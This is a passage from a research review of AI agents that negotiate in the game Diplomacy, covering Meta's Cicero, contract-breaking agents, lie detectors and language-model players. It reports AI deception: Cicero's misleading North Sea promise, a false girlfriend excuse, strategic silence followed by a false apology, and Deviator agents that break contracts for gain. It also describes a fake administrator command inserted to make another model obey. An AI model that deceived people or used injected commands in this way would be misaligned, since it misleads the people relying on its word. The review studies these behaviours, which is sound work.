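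The next check compares the message with the intent. Cicero estimates how likely its planned orders would seem to someone who had read the conversation, with and without the new message. If the message makes those orders noticeably less likely, Cicero drops it. The check caught 65% of the messages that contradicted their intent, but it also blocked 24% of the others. The test included only 20 contradictions, so the 65% is a rough figure.

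A sensible message that matches the plan can also be a mistake. Because intents contain Cicero's real plans, the model might tell a player that Cicero plans to attack them. To prevent this, Cicero takes eight candidate messages and reruns its planning with the recipient as if it had sent each one. It then estimates how well its planned orders would do against the recipient's new policy. If the choice of message matters enough, which the team expected about 15% of the time, Cicero discards the three worst and picks one of the others at random. When experts compared a discarded message with one that Cicero kept and had a preference, they chose the kept message only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

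Simpler rules block insults, repeated messages and strings of very short replies. Another rule blocks about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "previous game". The model had learned from people who chatted about their lives and past games, and it would invent similar details about itself.

### One turn with England

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the whole system with a game in which Cicero plays France and is stuck in a fight with England that benefits neither country. Cicero suggests ending the fight so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. The researchers then tried three different replies.

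| England's reply | Cicero's assessment | Cicero's orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It will leave the English Channel if Cicero's fleet returns to the North Atlantic | 85% chance that England withdraws to the North Sea | The fleet returns and the armies start to leave the coast |
| It can't trust Cicero after fighting it all game | About 90% chance that England attacks | The fleet attacks Edinburgh and the armies stay to defend |
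| It will leave the Channel if Cicero moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland | Moving the armies would leave Cicero too exposed | The fleet returns but the armies stay to defend |

When the first reply arrives, the anchor policy changes, because people who write such a message usually withdraw. Cicero then plans with England as its partner to test whether withdrawing also makes sense for England. It does, because withdrawing would free England to fight Russia. Cicero combines this result with its predictions for the other five players and finds that it can safely send its fleet away and use its armies elsewhere.

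Those orders become Cicero's half of the intent behind its reply. England's half would be the move to the North Sea, if that suits Cicero best among England's likely moves. The language model writes candidate messages based on this intent, and the filters remove any that are confused, contradict the withdrawal or give England a reason to attack. Cicero sends one of the remaining messages, usually within about 30 seconds of England's.

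The third reply is the most revealing. England offers the same withdrawal but asks for more in return, and an agent that only imitated people might well agree to all of it. Cicero accepts the part that requires it to give up little and keeps its armies where they are. The researchers chose this example to demonstrate what the design can do, so it doesn't show how often Cicero judges an offer this well.

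Cicero replans whenever it sends or receives a message. When time runs out, it submits the orders from its latest plan. A conversation with Italy can therefore change orders that Cicero has already described to England.

Cicero also has to decide when to send a message. A separate model learned this from human games, but the strongest 5% of players send almost two and a half times as many messages per turn as the average player, so the team added rules that make Cicero write more often. For example, in the first two game years, it tries to contact every player at the start of each turn.

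### What an intent can't express

Some mistakes still get through the filters. In one test game, Cicero played Austria and asked Italy to move an army to Venice. Later in the conversation, it told Italy it didn't like the move to Venice. Italy, played by one of the researchers, pointed out that the move had been Cicero's idea. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that such errors attracted little attention in real games because players had only five minutes per turn, and people make similar mistakes when in a hurry.

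The design also limits what the planner can control in a message. An intent consists of orders, so it specifies which unit should go where but not why. The planner cannot direct the language model to ask a question, give an explanation or share useful information about a third player. Cicero's messages still do these things because the language model imitates human messages. The team considered intents that would also cover a message's tone or discussion of other players' moves, but decided against them because they are harder to infer from human messages and harder for the planner to choose.

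The planner also evaluates messages only by their effect on the current turn. An intent does include orders for the next few turns, but these come from a model that imitates people. The value function uses only the board and recent orders, so it can rate a position with weak neighbours above one with strong neighbours, but it can't account for England being more likely to help next year because Cicero kept its promise this year. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero doesn't model how its messages affect its relationships over the course of a game. A human player might give up a centre now to keep an ally for the next five years, but Cicero can't calculate the value of that ally's trust.

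## How well did Cicero do against people, and how much did its talk matter?

Cicero scored well above average in an online league in 2022. It is much harder to tell how much its messages helped, because Cicero also chooses its orders very well.

### Forty anonymous games

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues entered Cicero in 40 league games on webDiplomacy.net, each against six people. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. Games ended after game year 1908 and used sum-of-squares scoring. Cicero sent 5,277 messages, or about eight per turn across its six conversations.

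Cicero's average score was 25.8%, about 1.8 times the 14.3% that each of the seven players would get from an equal split. This is a better comparison than the 12.4% average of its 82 opponents, which follows from Cicero's score because the six opponents in each game share whatever Cicero doesn't get.

Cicero ranked 10th of 83 in Brown and colleagues' list of participants' average scores. Six of the nine people above it had played only one game, so they needed just one good result to rank there. Among the 46 participants who played more than one game, Cicero came fourth, in the top 10%. Among the 19 who played five or more, it came second, behind a person who averaged 35% over 11 games.

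Within the league, Cicero also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. Each could play up to six games, and only their best three counted. This rule favoured those who played often, and only six played five games or more.

Diplodocus's score over 50 games against people, played without messages, had a standard error of four points. Cicero played 40 games, so the standard error of its score was probably similar. Cicero was therefore clearly better than the league's average player, but its exact rank among the best players is uncertain.

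### What the league couldn't measure

No silent version of Cicero played in the league, so nobody can tell how much of its score came from tactics and how much from talk. SearchBot and Diplodocus-High scored about the same as Cicero against people in games without messages, at 26.6% and 27%. Cicero's messages could still have been useful, because its opponents in the league could talk to each other, and a silent agent would have faced six people who were free to arrange attacks on it.

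Expert players seem to have been more impressed by Cicero's tactics than by its conversation. One of the Cicero researchers, who had placed third in that year's North American championship, said so in the comments on a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz had called the tactics mediocre after watching a sample game, but acknowledged having played only one tournament game himself.

The two also disagreed about the fixed end date. Mowshowitz thought it helped Cicero, while the researcher thought it hurt, because Cicero handles endgames well. There is some logic to Mowshowitz's view, because a reputation for loyalty is worth less as a known last turn approaches, and Cicero's planner doesn't account for the long-term value of loyalty. All the league games ended in the same year, so the results can't show who was right.

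The league also doesn't show how people treat a negotiator they know is a program. The website tells users that it takes part in AI research, but nobody told the players which games included an AI. The researchers wanted to keep players from seeking out the agent to attack it, as several said they had tried to do in an earlier experiment without messages. They also wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person. No message during a game suggested that anyone had noticed the AI, although one player voiced a suspicion about one of Cicero's accounts after a game.

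### Did talking change the orders?

Brown and colleagues measured one effect of conversation in the league games by comparing Cicero's final orders with the ones it would have given at the start of each turn, before anyone had spoken. They also worked out what Diplodocus-High, which ignores messages, would have ordered in the same positions. The table shows averages per game, and support includes both support given and support received.

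| Source of the orders | Supports for a move that the other player made | Supports that changed the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cicero, after talking | 2.60 | 1.48 |
| Cicero, before talking | 2.08 | 1.10 |
| Diplodocus-High | 1.58 | 0.98 |
| People in the same games | 3.51 | 1.72 |

Talking during the turn increased the number of matching supports by a quarter, or about one more every two games. People still coordinated better than Cicero.

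This comparison probably understates the effect of talk, because it changes only Cicero's orders and keeps those of the other players, who had already talked to Cicero. It also leaves out benefits that don't involve support, such as concessions, which can be worth a centre. In one test game, Cicero played France and one of the researchers played Turkey, and both claimed Tunis. Cicero suggested that Turkey take Serbia and Rome instead. When the researcher called those targets impossible, Cicero named the moves that would get Turkey to Rome, and the researcher gave way.

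Messages can also repair a relationship. In the collection by Dharna and colleagues, Markus Zijlstra, the expert who recalled Diplodocus's risky play, describes a common pattern in Cicero's messages. Cicero would stop answering an ally when it planned something the ally wouldn't like, then apologize on the next turn for not seeing their message in time. The ally would often accept the excuse and keep cooperating, as long as Cicero didn't use it on them repeatedly.

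### Games in which people knew

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games to study Cicero's communication separately from its tactics. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 per game and told them in advance that they would face a program. Each game had two to four people, with copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Each turn lasted ten minutes, and games usually ended after 14 turns.

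Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but its copies filled 99 of the 168 seats, or 59%, so they would have won about 14 games if everyone had been equally good. In that case, Cicero would have won 20 or more games only about 1% of the time. Per seat, Cicero won 20% of the time and people won 6%.

Cicero also averaged more centres than people did with every country.

| Country | People's average centres | Cicero's average centres |
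| --- | --- | --- |
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 |

Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people kept up with Cicero when playing Italy because Italy requires careful coordination between armies and fleets. But the samples are small; people played England only five times, for example.

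Each person faced between three and five copies of Cicero, and the copies may also have benefited from having the same habits, as copies of DORA did. The league had only one Cicero per game, so it gives better evidence of how strong a single Cicero is.

### Measuring persuasion

A player who follows a suggestion may have planned the same move all along. To tell persuasion from coincidence, Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded what players intended before they talked:

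1. Before each negotiation, people entered the orders they planned to give. For Cicero, the researchers recorded the intents it used to write its messages.
2. A language model converted each message into the moves it mentioned. The team trained it on conversations that annotators had translated into a formal notation.
3. At the end of the turn, the team compared these moves with the players' final orders.

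An attempt at persuasion succeeds if the suggested move is in the recipient's final orders but wasn't in their original plan. If Germany plans to move a fleet to the North Sea, but England suggests Sweden and Germany goes there instead, England has persuaded Germany. If Germany had already planned to go to Sweden, the attempt doesn't count as a success.

A *broken commitment* is a move that a player promises or agrees to make but leaves out of their final orders. The definition includes honest changes of plan, so a broken commitment isn't necessarily a lie.

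| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages with a detected broken commitment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

About 8% of messages from both people and Cicero contained an attempt to persuade, or roughly 180 attempts between people and 560 from Cicero to people. With that many attempts, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 21.1% and 10.9%.

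Less persuasive writing is only one possible reason for the gap. People knew that some of the other players were programs, and they may have resisted suggestions from players they suspected. The measure may also put Cicero at a disadvantage, because Cicero tends to suggest moves that the recipient is already likely to make, and a suggestion counts as a failure if the recipient had already planned the move.

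Experts checked the automatic detectors on about 4,800 messages. The persuasion detector had a *precision* of 0.81, meaning that 81% of the cases it flagged were real. The detector for broken commitments had a precision of only 0.51. It flagged 20 messages correctly and 19 wrongly, and missed another eight. In one false alarm, Italy had promised to retreat to Budapest if an enemy drove its unit out of Serbia, and the detector misclassified this as a plan to move to Serbia.

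The detector also misses false offers of alliance, because it checks only specific moves. The figures of 1.5% for messages between people and 0.76% for messages from Cicero to people come from 35 and 53 flagged messages. If about half of these flags are errors, and the detector makes errors more often on people's messages than on Cicero's, the real difference could be much smaller.

### Suspicion

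Players also marked messages they received that seemed to be lies. They suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages and 7.1% of messages from other people, although Cicero broke fewer detected commitments than people did. Players weren't good at spotting lies. People marked 45 of their own messages to each other as lies, and the recipients caught only five.

People also lied more often to Cicero than to each other. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, or 5.3%, compared with 2.0% of their messages to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these rates as 3.7% and 0.6%, but those are shares of all the messages people sent, and people sent more than twice as many to Cicero as to each other. The researchers suggest that people expected Cicero not to hold a grudge.

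In 42 survey responses, 52% disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AI players, while 31% disagreed when asked about other players in general. 17% agreed that the AI players communicated transparently, and 45% said this about the human players. These opinions might reflect Cicero's messages or a general distrust of programs. The study can't separate the two because it had no comparison group of players who didn't know about the AI.

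Players also guessed which opponents were programs. Wongkamjan and colleagues scored the guesses with an *F-score*, which combines the share of a player's accusations that were right with the share of the programs they found, and has a maximum of 1. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end of the game. Among people who hadn't played Cicero before, the final average was 0.77. The researchers conclude that Cicero can no longer pass as human once people know that such agents might be present.

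The F-score of 0.81 shows that people came to suspect most of their opponents, but not that they could tell Cicero from a person. About two thirds of each person's opponents were copies of Cicero. Someone who accused all six opponents would have found every copy, and about two thirds of the accusations would have been correct, which gives an F-score of about 0.8. Only 29% of survey responses agreed with the statement "I am able to identify all AIs."

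### When Cicero talks to Cicero

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games with a Cicero in all seven seats. In each game, three randomly chosen copies could send messages and the other four were silent. The messages were of one kind per game, with 60 games for each:

- *Full language*: Cicero's ordinary messages.
- *Moves only*: only messages about game actions.
- *Random*: messages from earlier human games, with the same sender, recipient and game year but usually no connection to the position.

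The researchers then estimated how much the messages and the starting country each contributed to a player's final number of centres. The most effective messages, those from the moves-only version, added 0.2 centres compared with random ones. Playing France added 2.8 centres compared with playing Russia, the median country. This effect was 14 times as large, which the researchers see as support for their view that Cicero wins through tactics.

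The comparison's baseline is random messages, so the 0.2 measures the benefit of sending messages that make sense, not the benefit of talking over staying silent. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Seven equal players would average 4.9 centres, so an advantage of 0.9 would be substantial.

How much Cicero's messages matter also depends on who receives them. Copies of Cicero already predict each other well because they share the same planner and models of human play. They also check whether a proposal makes sense for the player who sent it, so a well-written message may add little. But a person doesn't know what Cicero is planning and may read its silence as a threat.

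In Brown and colleagues' simulated games, the value of talk depended heavily on who was listening. Against six ordinary Ciceros, a Cicero that sent no messages and ignored any it received scored 10.5%, compared with the 14.3% expected of an equally strong player. Against six agents that imitated people, a Cicero that read messages but sent none scored 13.7%, while one that also sent them scored 32.0%. A version that sent about four times as many messages scored 50.4%.

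Talk added about 4 percentage points with one kind of artificial listener and 18 with another. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of its effect with people, who are unlikely to respond to the sheer number of messages as the imitators did.

### The closest thing to a test with people

A direct test of how much Cicero's talk matters would have it play many games against people, with its messages switched on in some and off in others. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned a smaller test of 5 to 10 games, in which Cicero could send people only messages about moves. This would have compared two ways of talking, with no games in which Cicero was silent, and so few games could have detected only a very large difference.

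The same group's next study, *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024), gave people Cicero's advice while they played. It covered 12 games and 41 players, some of them complete beginners. On each turn, the software randomly gave each person suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither. Copies of Cicero filled the other seats and won eight games. If all the players had been equally skilled, those seats would have won about six. That difference could easily be luck, and the people had Cicero's help on many turns.

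The researchers then estimated how the advice affected the number of centres players gained each turn. Players did best when advised on both moves and messages, slightly better than average with moves alone, and worse than average with messages alone. This suggests that Cicero's messages are most useful alongside the plan they were written for. The estimated effects were small. For example, a turn without any advice reduced a player's gain by about 0.05 centres.

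The advice also had a limited chance to work, because players rarely sent the suggested messages as written. Beginners accepted 6.3% of the suggested messages and 32.6% of the suggested moves. Experienced players accepted 3.4% of the messages and 6.4% of the moves. Players often reworded a message, and sometimes they had a better idea. In one game, a player controlling Italy had taken Warsaw from Russia, and Russia asked why. The software suggested replies that avoided the question. The player ignored them, asked Turkey to support the unit in Warsaw, and held the city.

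## Do these agents keep their word?

Nothing in Diplomacy enforces an agreement, so an agent keeps its promises only if its design or its incentives lead it to. The effect of incentives is easiest to study in games between programs, because researchers can change how the other players respond to a broken promise and replay the game thousands of times.

### Contracts between programs

Kramár and colleagues, a team at DeepMind, took the no-press agents that Anthony and colleagues had trained and added two ways to make agreements about the coming turn:

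- *Mutual Proposal*: Each pair of players can agree only on peace. Neither may then enter a province that the other occupies or a centre that the other owns, or help anyone else to do so. The agreement takes effect if both propose it.
- *Propose-Choose*: Each player can offer every other player a contract that fixes all the orders both of them will give. Each then chooses one contract from those it has offered or received, and a contract takes effect only if both sides choose it.

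The agents judge a contract by simulating the next turn with and without it. In Propose-Choose, they look for the contract with the highest *Nash bargaining score*, which multiplies the two players' gains:

(d₁ − n₁)(d₂ − n₂)

Here d is a player's chance of winning with the contract and n is the chance without it. Suppose player A has a 10% chance without a contract and player B has a 20% chance. The first possible contract would raise these to 16% and 22%, and the second to 14% and 24%. Both add 8 percentage points in total, but the score multiplies the two players' gains, giving 6 × 2 = 12 for the first and 4 × 4 = 16 for the second. The agents therefore prefer the second contract, which divides the gains more evenly. The values for n also account for deals that each player could make with someone else.

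Contracts were binding in the first experiments. Agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as versions that did not communicate under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal.

### When breaking a contract pays

Kramár and colleagues then let agents break their contracts. A *Simple Deviator* negotiates like the others but chooses its orders as if it had no contract. A *Conditional Deviator* assumes that its partner will keep the contract, and breaks it whenever doing so raises its own expected score. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

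The team tried two defences, both of which work because every player sees the orders after each turn. *Binary Negotiators* make no further deals with a player who has broken a contract with them. *Sanctioning Agents* also try to hurt that player for the rest of the game, by choosing orders that maximize

V_i − αV_j

where V_i is the agent's own chance of winning, V_j is the contract-breaker's, and α sets the weight on punishment. The team set α to 1. Suppose one set of orders gives the Sanctioning Agent a 20% chance and the contract-breaker 25%, while another gives them 18% and 15%. The agent picks the second, giving up 2 points to cost the other player 10.

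Refusing further deals with deviators greatly reduced their advantage, and punishing them worked even better. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, each deviator won much less often than each Sanctioning Agent.

A more patient deviator could still gain a little. The *Learned Deviator* keeps every contract until the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and its partners' ability to retaliate is low enough. The researchers tuned both thresholds in games against six Sanctioning Agents. With the best settings, the Learned Deviator kept 99.8% of its contracts under Mutual Proposal and 99.7% under Propose-Choose, and won 1.7% and 1.0% more often than its opponents. Under Mutual Proposal, it broke contracts on turn 82 on average, in games that lasted about 101 turns.

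Honesty was therefore the better strategy as long as betrayed players could still do serious damage and enough players were willing to punish betrayal. An agent can also keep most of its promises and still break the one that matters. The Learned Deviator won about 53% of the games in which it broke a contract, though it did so when its position made betrayal attractive.

The Sanctioning Agents punished because the researchers programmed them to. Punishing another player also hurts the punisher's own results, so agents that could learn might stop doing it, and breaking contracts would become advantageous again. Kramár and colleagues suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or a system for tracking reputations, could help deter agents from breaking contracts.

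### Four kinds of dishonesty

These experiments measured broken contracts, but negotiators using ordinary language can be dishonest in other ways. In the earlier example, Turkey asks Austria to support an attack on Rumania, but Austria could take Bulgaria from Turkey instead.

- *Lying* means saying something you believe is false so that someone else will believe it. Austria promises support when it already plans to take Bulgaria.
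- *Breaking a promise* means not doing what you said you would. Austria intends to help but changes its orders after Russia makes a better offer.
- *Withholding* means keeping back something the other player would want to know. Austria plans to take Bulgaria and doesn't answer Turkey.
- *Misleading* means giving someone a false belief by any means, including true statements. Austria says that its army in Serbia could help against Rumania, which is true, and lets Turkey assume that it will.

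One act can belong to several of these categories. According to *Deception Through Half-Truths*, deception researchers study *withholding* less than false statements. You can find a broken promise by comparing messages with orders, but to identify a lie you need to know what the speaker planned when it spoke.

### How honest was Cicero designed to be?

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to, since its messages started from its actual plans. No part of the system was designed to plan one set of orders and describe another. But the design left several ways for Cicero to say things that were untrue or that it wouldn't stick to:

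- *Later turns.* A promise about next year didn't have to reflect any plan of Cicero's, because the planner chose orders only for the current turn.
- *Hostile plans.* People rarely tell a player honestly that they are about to attack. The language model therefore had few examples to follow when Cicero's plan was hostile, and such intents could be unlike anything in its training data.
- *Errors.* If the language model contradicted the plan in 7% of its messages and the filter caught 65% of these, as in the earlier tests, about 3% of the messages Cicero sent in the league, or more than 150, would have contradicted its plan. This is only a rough estimate, because the tests were small.
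- *Changes of plan.* Nothing required Cicero to warn players who were relying on a plan it had since changed.

Jonathan May, who co-wrote the 24-game study of Cicero's communication, took a harsher view. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, he says that Cicero repeats things Diplomacy players have said before and that its messages don't reflect what it is doing. This is hard to reconcile with the expert tests, in which most messages matched the plan, but the experts judged individual messages and May was describing whole games. If May is right, much of what Cicero said was unreliable, though not necessarily a lie.

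### The North Sea promise

In *AI Deception* (2023; journal version in *Patterns*, 2024), Park, Goldstein and colleagues examined transcripts of Cicero's games and called it "an expert liar". They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, which doesn't require an AI system to have beliefs or intentions of its own.

Their main example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero and Germany discussed a move into the North Sea, and Cicero then promised to support England there if anyone attacked. It later told Germany to go ahead, adding that England thought it had France's support. Cicero finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

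Cicero's developers had already offered a different explanation for this kind of behaviour. Answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official in December 2022, they wrote that Cicero might change its mind about its moves but didn't intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on the team, said the team could see that Cicero meant its messages when it sent them and changed its plan later.

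Park and colleagues argue that a change of plan can't explain the North Sea promise, because Cicero had already decided on the attack with Germany when it made the promise. But *We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the dispute, describes Cicero's first message to Germany as a question about which of them should move into the North Sea. Cicero could have asked that question, meant to support England when it wrote to England, and then changed its plan again before it next wrote to Germany.

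The essay says this is technically possible but an absurd way to think about deception. It argues that what matters is whether Cicero's messages and actions together look deceptive and harm another player. It also distinguishes someone who changes plans and promptly tells those affected from someone who says nothing and lets them carry on.

The messages show that Cicero misled England and withheld information from it. By the final message to Germany, Cicero no longer intended to provide the support it had promised, and it described England's mistaken belief. Whether the original promise was a lie depends on what Cicero planned when it made the promise, which the messages alone don't show. Two changes of plan in such a short exchange would look suspicious in a person, but they are more plausible in a system that replans after every message. That replanning also makes its promises less dependable.

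### Other accusations

Park and colleagues give three more examples, which show different kinds of dishonesty.

| What Cicero did | What this shows | What remains unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As France, it agreed with England to create a demilitarized zone, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England | Going back on an agreement | Whether it had any plan to respect the zone when it agreed |
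| As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement, then said it had expected Russia to attack first | A broken promise | Whether the explanation was the real reason for the attack |
| After a 10-minute technical failure, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend | A false and misleading statement | Whether to call it a lie when the system had no plan to deceive |

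The girlfriend message is the clearest falsehood, but it is weak evidence about Cicero's strategy. Cicero's planner chooses orders and can't invent a girlfriend. The language model was trained on messages from people who explained their absences, and it produced a similar explanation. Park and colleagues point out that the message may still have helped Cicero by making the other player trust it as a person.

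These examples show that Cicero could mislead people and break agreements, but not how often it did, because the researchers were looking for deception and selected cases that showed it. Cicero seemed to break fewer promises than people did in the 24-game study, but some of the promises it broke could still have been important.

### Silence followed by an excuse

Markus Zijlstra gave Dharna and colleagues better evidence of a recurring pattern. He explained why Cicero would ignore an ally and then apologize for not seeing their message in time. When Cicero planned to betray or annoy a player, it generated messages that were honest about its plans. A filter then rejected them all because sending them would have hurt Cicero's position. The same thing sometimes happened when an ally turned down Cicero's proposal and suggested something worse for Cicero.

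Suppose Cicero is playing Austria and plans to take Bulgaria from Turkey, its ally. Turkey asks for support against Rumania. The design can then lead to a false excuse in these steps:

1. The language model writes several possible replies based on Cicero's plan.
2. If a reply promises support, it contradicts the plan, so the consistency check is likely to reject it.
3. If a reply reveals the attack, it passes the consistency check. But the value filter predicts that Turkey would defend Bulgaria, which would make Cicero's plan less effective, so it rejects this reply too.
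4. If no acceptable reply remains, Cicero sends nothing and attacks.
5. On the next turn, Cicero wants to work with Turkey again. In human games, players often apologize for missing a message after a period of silence, so the language model writes a similar apology.
6. The apology doesn't contradict Cicero's new orders, and it may make Turkey more cooperative. It can therefore pass both checks even though it is false.

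The silence withheld information, while the excuse was a false statement that misled Turkey about why Cicero attacked. Cicero had received the message and replanned in response to it. But nobody told Cicero to deceive, and no part of the system had to work out that a false excuse would be useful. The filters checked whether messages matched Cicero's plans and served its interests, but not whether its statements about the past were true.

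Zijlstra's explanation doesn't quite match the published design, in which the value filter discards only the three worst of eight messages. Other filters may have removed the remaining five, or the version he observed may have been stricter. He says Cicero used the excuse "quite often" but gives no count.

Cicero's developers acknowledged from the start that it withheld information. Noam Brown, one of the lead researchers, says in Screenshot's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans* that they filtered out the most extreme forms of deception, but that Cicero would sometimes "strategically leave out information". This was partly deliberate, since the value filter was there to make Cicero withhold information.

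The developers also had a practical reason to limit lying. In Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, Goff says that Cicero performed better when it didn't lie, and that it had learned this as the best human players do. But Cicero's planner couldn't have learned it that way, because it didn't calculate how a lie would affect later relationships. Its designers built in a preference for honest messages, whereas the Learned Deviator learned to keep its contracts because its opponents punished it for breaking them.

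### Spotting offers that are too good to be true

People can protect themselves from some of this deception if they know they are talking to a program. Park and colleagues recommend laws requiring AI systems to be clearly distinguishable from people. Such laws would have made the girlfriend excuse useless. But the person playing Turkey could know that Austria is a program and still not know whether its offer of support is genuine.

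Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, built CTRL-D, a detector for suspicious offers. It first converts a message into the orders it proposes, then uses Cicero's value function to calculate three numbers. Player j makes the offer and player i receives it. â stands for proposed orders, and a for the orders each player might otherwise give.

- *Bait* is how much the recipient would gain by accepting a genuine offer: u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(a_i, â_j).
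- *Switch* is how much the recipient would lose if they accepted and the proposer broke the agreement: u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(â_i, a_j).
- *Edge* is how much a proposer who planned to break the agreement would gain if the recipient accepted: u_j(â_i, a_j) − u_j(a_i, a_j).

Suppose Turkey plans to hold Bulgaria with support from a second army, and Austria offers to support an attack on Rumania instead. If both follow the proposal, Turkey's expected score is 20%. If Turkey keeps to its own plan while Austria gives the promised support, Turkey's expected score is 15%, so the bait is 5 points. If Turkey attacks Rumania and Austria takes Bulgaria, Turkey's expected score falls to 9%, so the switch is 11 points. That betrayal gives Austria an expected score of 18%, compared with 14% if Turkey had stayed to defend, so the edge is 4 points.

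A small neural network flags messages based on these numbers and the messages' wording. Wongkamjan and colleagues trained it on messages from 12 human games in which players had marked their own lies. They then tested it on 1,000 other messages from those games, including 80 lies. As a baseline, they prompted the 8-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3.1 either to judge each message directly or to compare the proposed moves with the orders that Cicero predicted.

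| Detector | Share of lies caught | Share of flagged messages that were lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CTRL-D | 24% | 95% |
| CTRL-D with some proposals corrected by hand | 30% | 96% |
| Llama, direct judgment | 55% | 10% |
| Llama, comparison with predicted orders | 7% | 15% |

CTRL-D caught 19 of the 80 lies and raised one false alarm, when Germany could have gained by betraying Russia but kept its promise. Llama's direct judgments caught more lies by flagging almost half of all messages. Since 8% of the messages were lies, flagging messages at random would have been nearly as accurate.

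The detector needs a proposal to analyse. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no moves it could extract. It is therefore poorly suited to catching the false excuses Zijlstra described, and it can't flag a message Cicero never sends.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran CTRL-D on a larger collection of Diplomacy games from Meta, where it flagged 1.4% of messages. Human reviewers compared what the senders of the flagged messages had committed to with their final orders, and judged 73% of the messages deceptive. This comparison can't separate lies from honest changes of plan, a problem that also arises in the dispute over Cicero. The researchers have not yet tested whether the warnings help people during live games.

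## How do general-purpose language models play and negotiate?

Cicero needed a separate planner to choose its orders, and its developers trained each part of it for Diplomacy. A general-purpose language model can now read a description of the board, exchange messages with the other players and write its own orders, even without training for the game. This makes an agent much easier to build, but the model has no equivalent of Cicero's intent to tie its messages to its orders. It can promise support and then order something else, even if it didn't plan to deceive anyone.

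Developers can improve such a player by changing its *prompt*, the text they give it before it acts. They can also *fine-tune* it, training it further on examples from the game, or give it a library of written skills to look up as it plays. In the games described below, models play only against other programs. Only one study involves people, and it analyses messages from past games between people.

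### Letting any model play

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presented software that lets any language model play full-press Diplomacy without extra training. Small models struggle with a bare list of positions, so the software does some of the analysis for them. For each unit, it describes the neighbouring provinces and finds the nearest enemy units and the nearest centres to capture. It also lists the legal orders and the results of earlier turns. Each model keeps a private diary and labels every other player on a five-step scale from "enemy" to "ally".

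The models exchange messages and then submit orders. If a model takes more than 30 seconds or writes an invalid order, the software prompts the model again, and if that fails, the unit stays in place. This lets a model with 24 billion parameters finish a game for about $1.

Duffy and colleagues tested more than a dozen models as France, for 20 games each, against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Games ended in 1925 at the latest. A model scored one point for each year it survived and one for each centre it held at the end, plus one for every remaining year if it won early. Larger models generally scored higher, and OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 scored highest. The models still made many basic mistakes, and the game rejected 6% to 14% of their orders.

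o3 stayed on better terms with the other players than Kimi-K2 did, even as its army grew. Duffy and colleagues suspected that these friendships held it back, because a player with many allies has fewer neighbours it is willing to attack. They therefore ran the same test without messages. o3's lead over Kimi-K2 was 3.1 points in the silent games (p = 0.021) and only 0.65 in the games with talk (p = 0.79). This fits their explanation, but with 20 games per model the difference between the two leads could be luck.

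The prompt strongly affected how the models played. With a plain prompt, Mistral-Small told its units to hold 58.9% of the time, which wastes most turns. Duffy and colleagues wrote three increasingly aggressive prompts. Under the last, which told the model that holding never wins, Mistral-Small's share of holds fell to 24.1%. Devstral-Small, playing France, won three games out of ten with the plain prompt and nine out of ten with the most aggressive one. The comparison between models used plain prompts, so a low score may partly reflect a cautious default style that a few sentences in the prompt could change.

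### Talking an enemy round

In another experiment, Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which every other player regarded Turkey as an enemy. The model playing Turkey had one round of negotiation to improve its standing, and the researchers told it which method to use. Mistral-Small played the other six countries. An attempt succeeded if a country raised its rating of Turkey even one step above "enemy".

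Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than reasoning or appeals to fairness and empathy. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive models. In another version, Turkey could insert a fake administrator's command telling the recipient to obey. This trick succeeded about as often as the best ordinary method but shifted the labels more than twice as far. It worked even for GPT-4.1-mini, which was otherwise rarely persuasive.

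Cicero's planner gave it some protection against tricks like Russia's false thanks. Mistral-Small had no separate planner, so one message could change how it labeled another player. However, the experiment measured changes in labels after one round of talk, and a friendlier label doesn't necessarily lead to friendlier orders. Larger models may also be harder to fool.

### Choosing orders one unit at a time

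*DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small language model with 8 billion parameters, to play no-press Diplomacy. A player with ten units and 26 possible orders for each has about 141 trillion combinations to choose from. Like DipNet, DipLLM instead picks orders one unit at a time, adding each order to the prompt before choosing the next, so it makes ten choices from about 26 options each.

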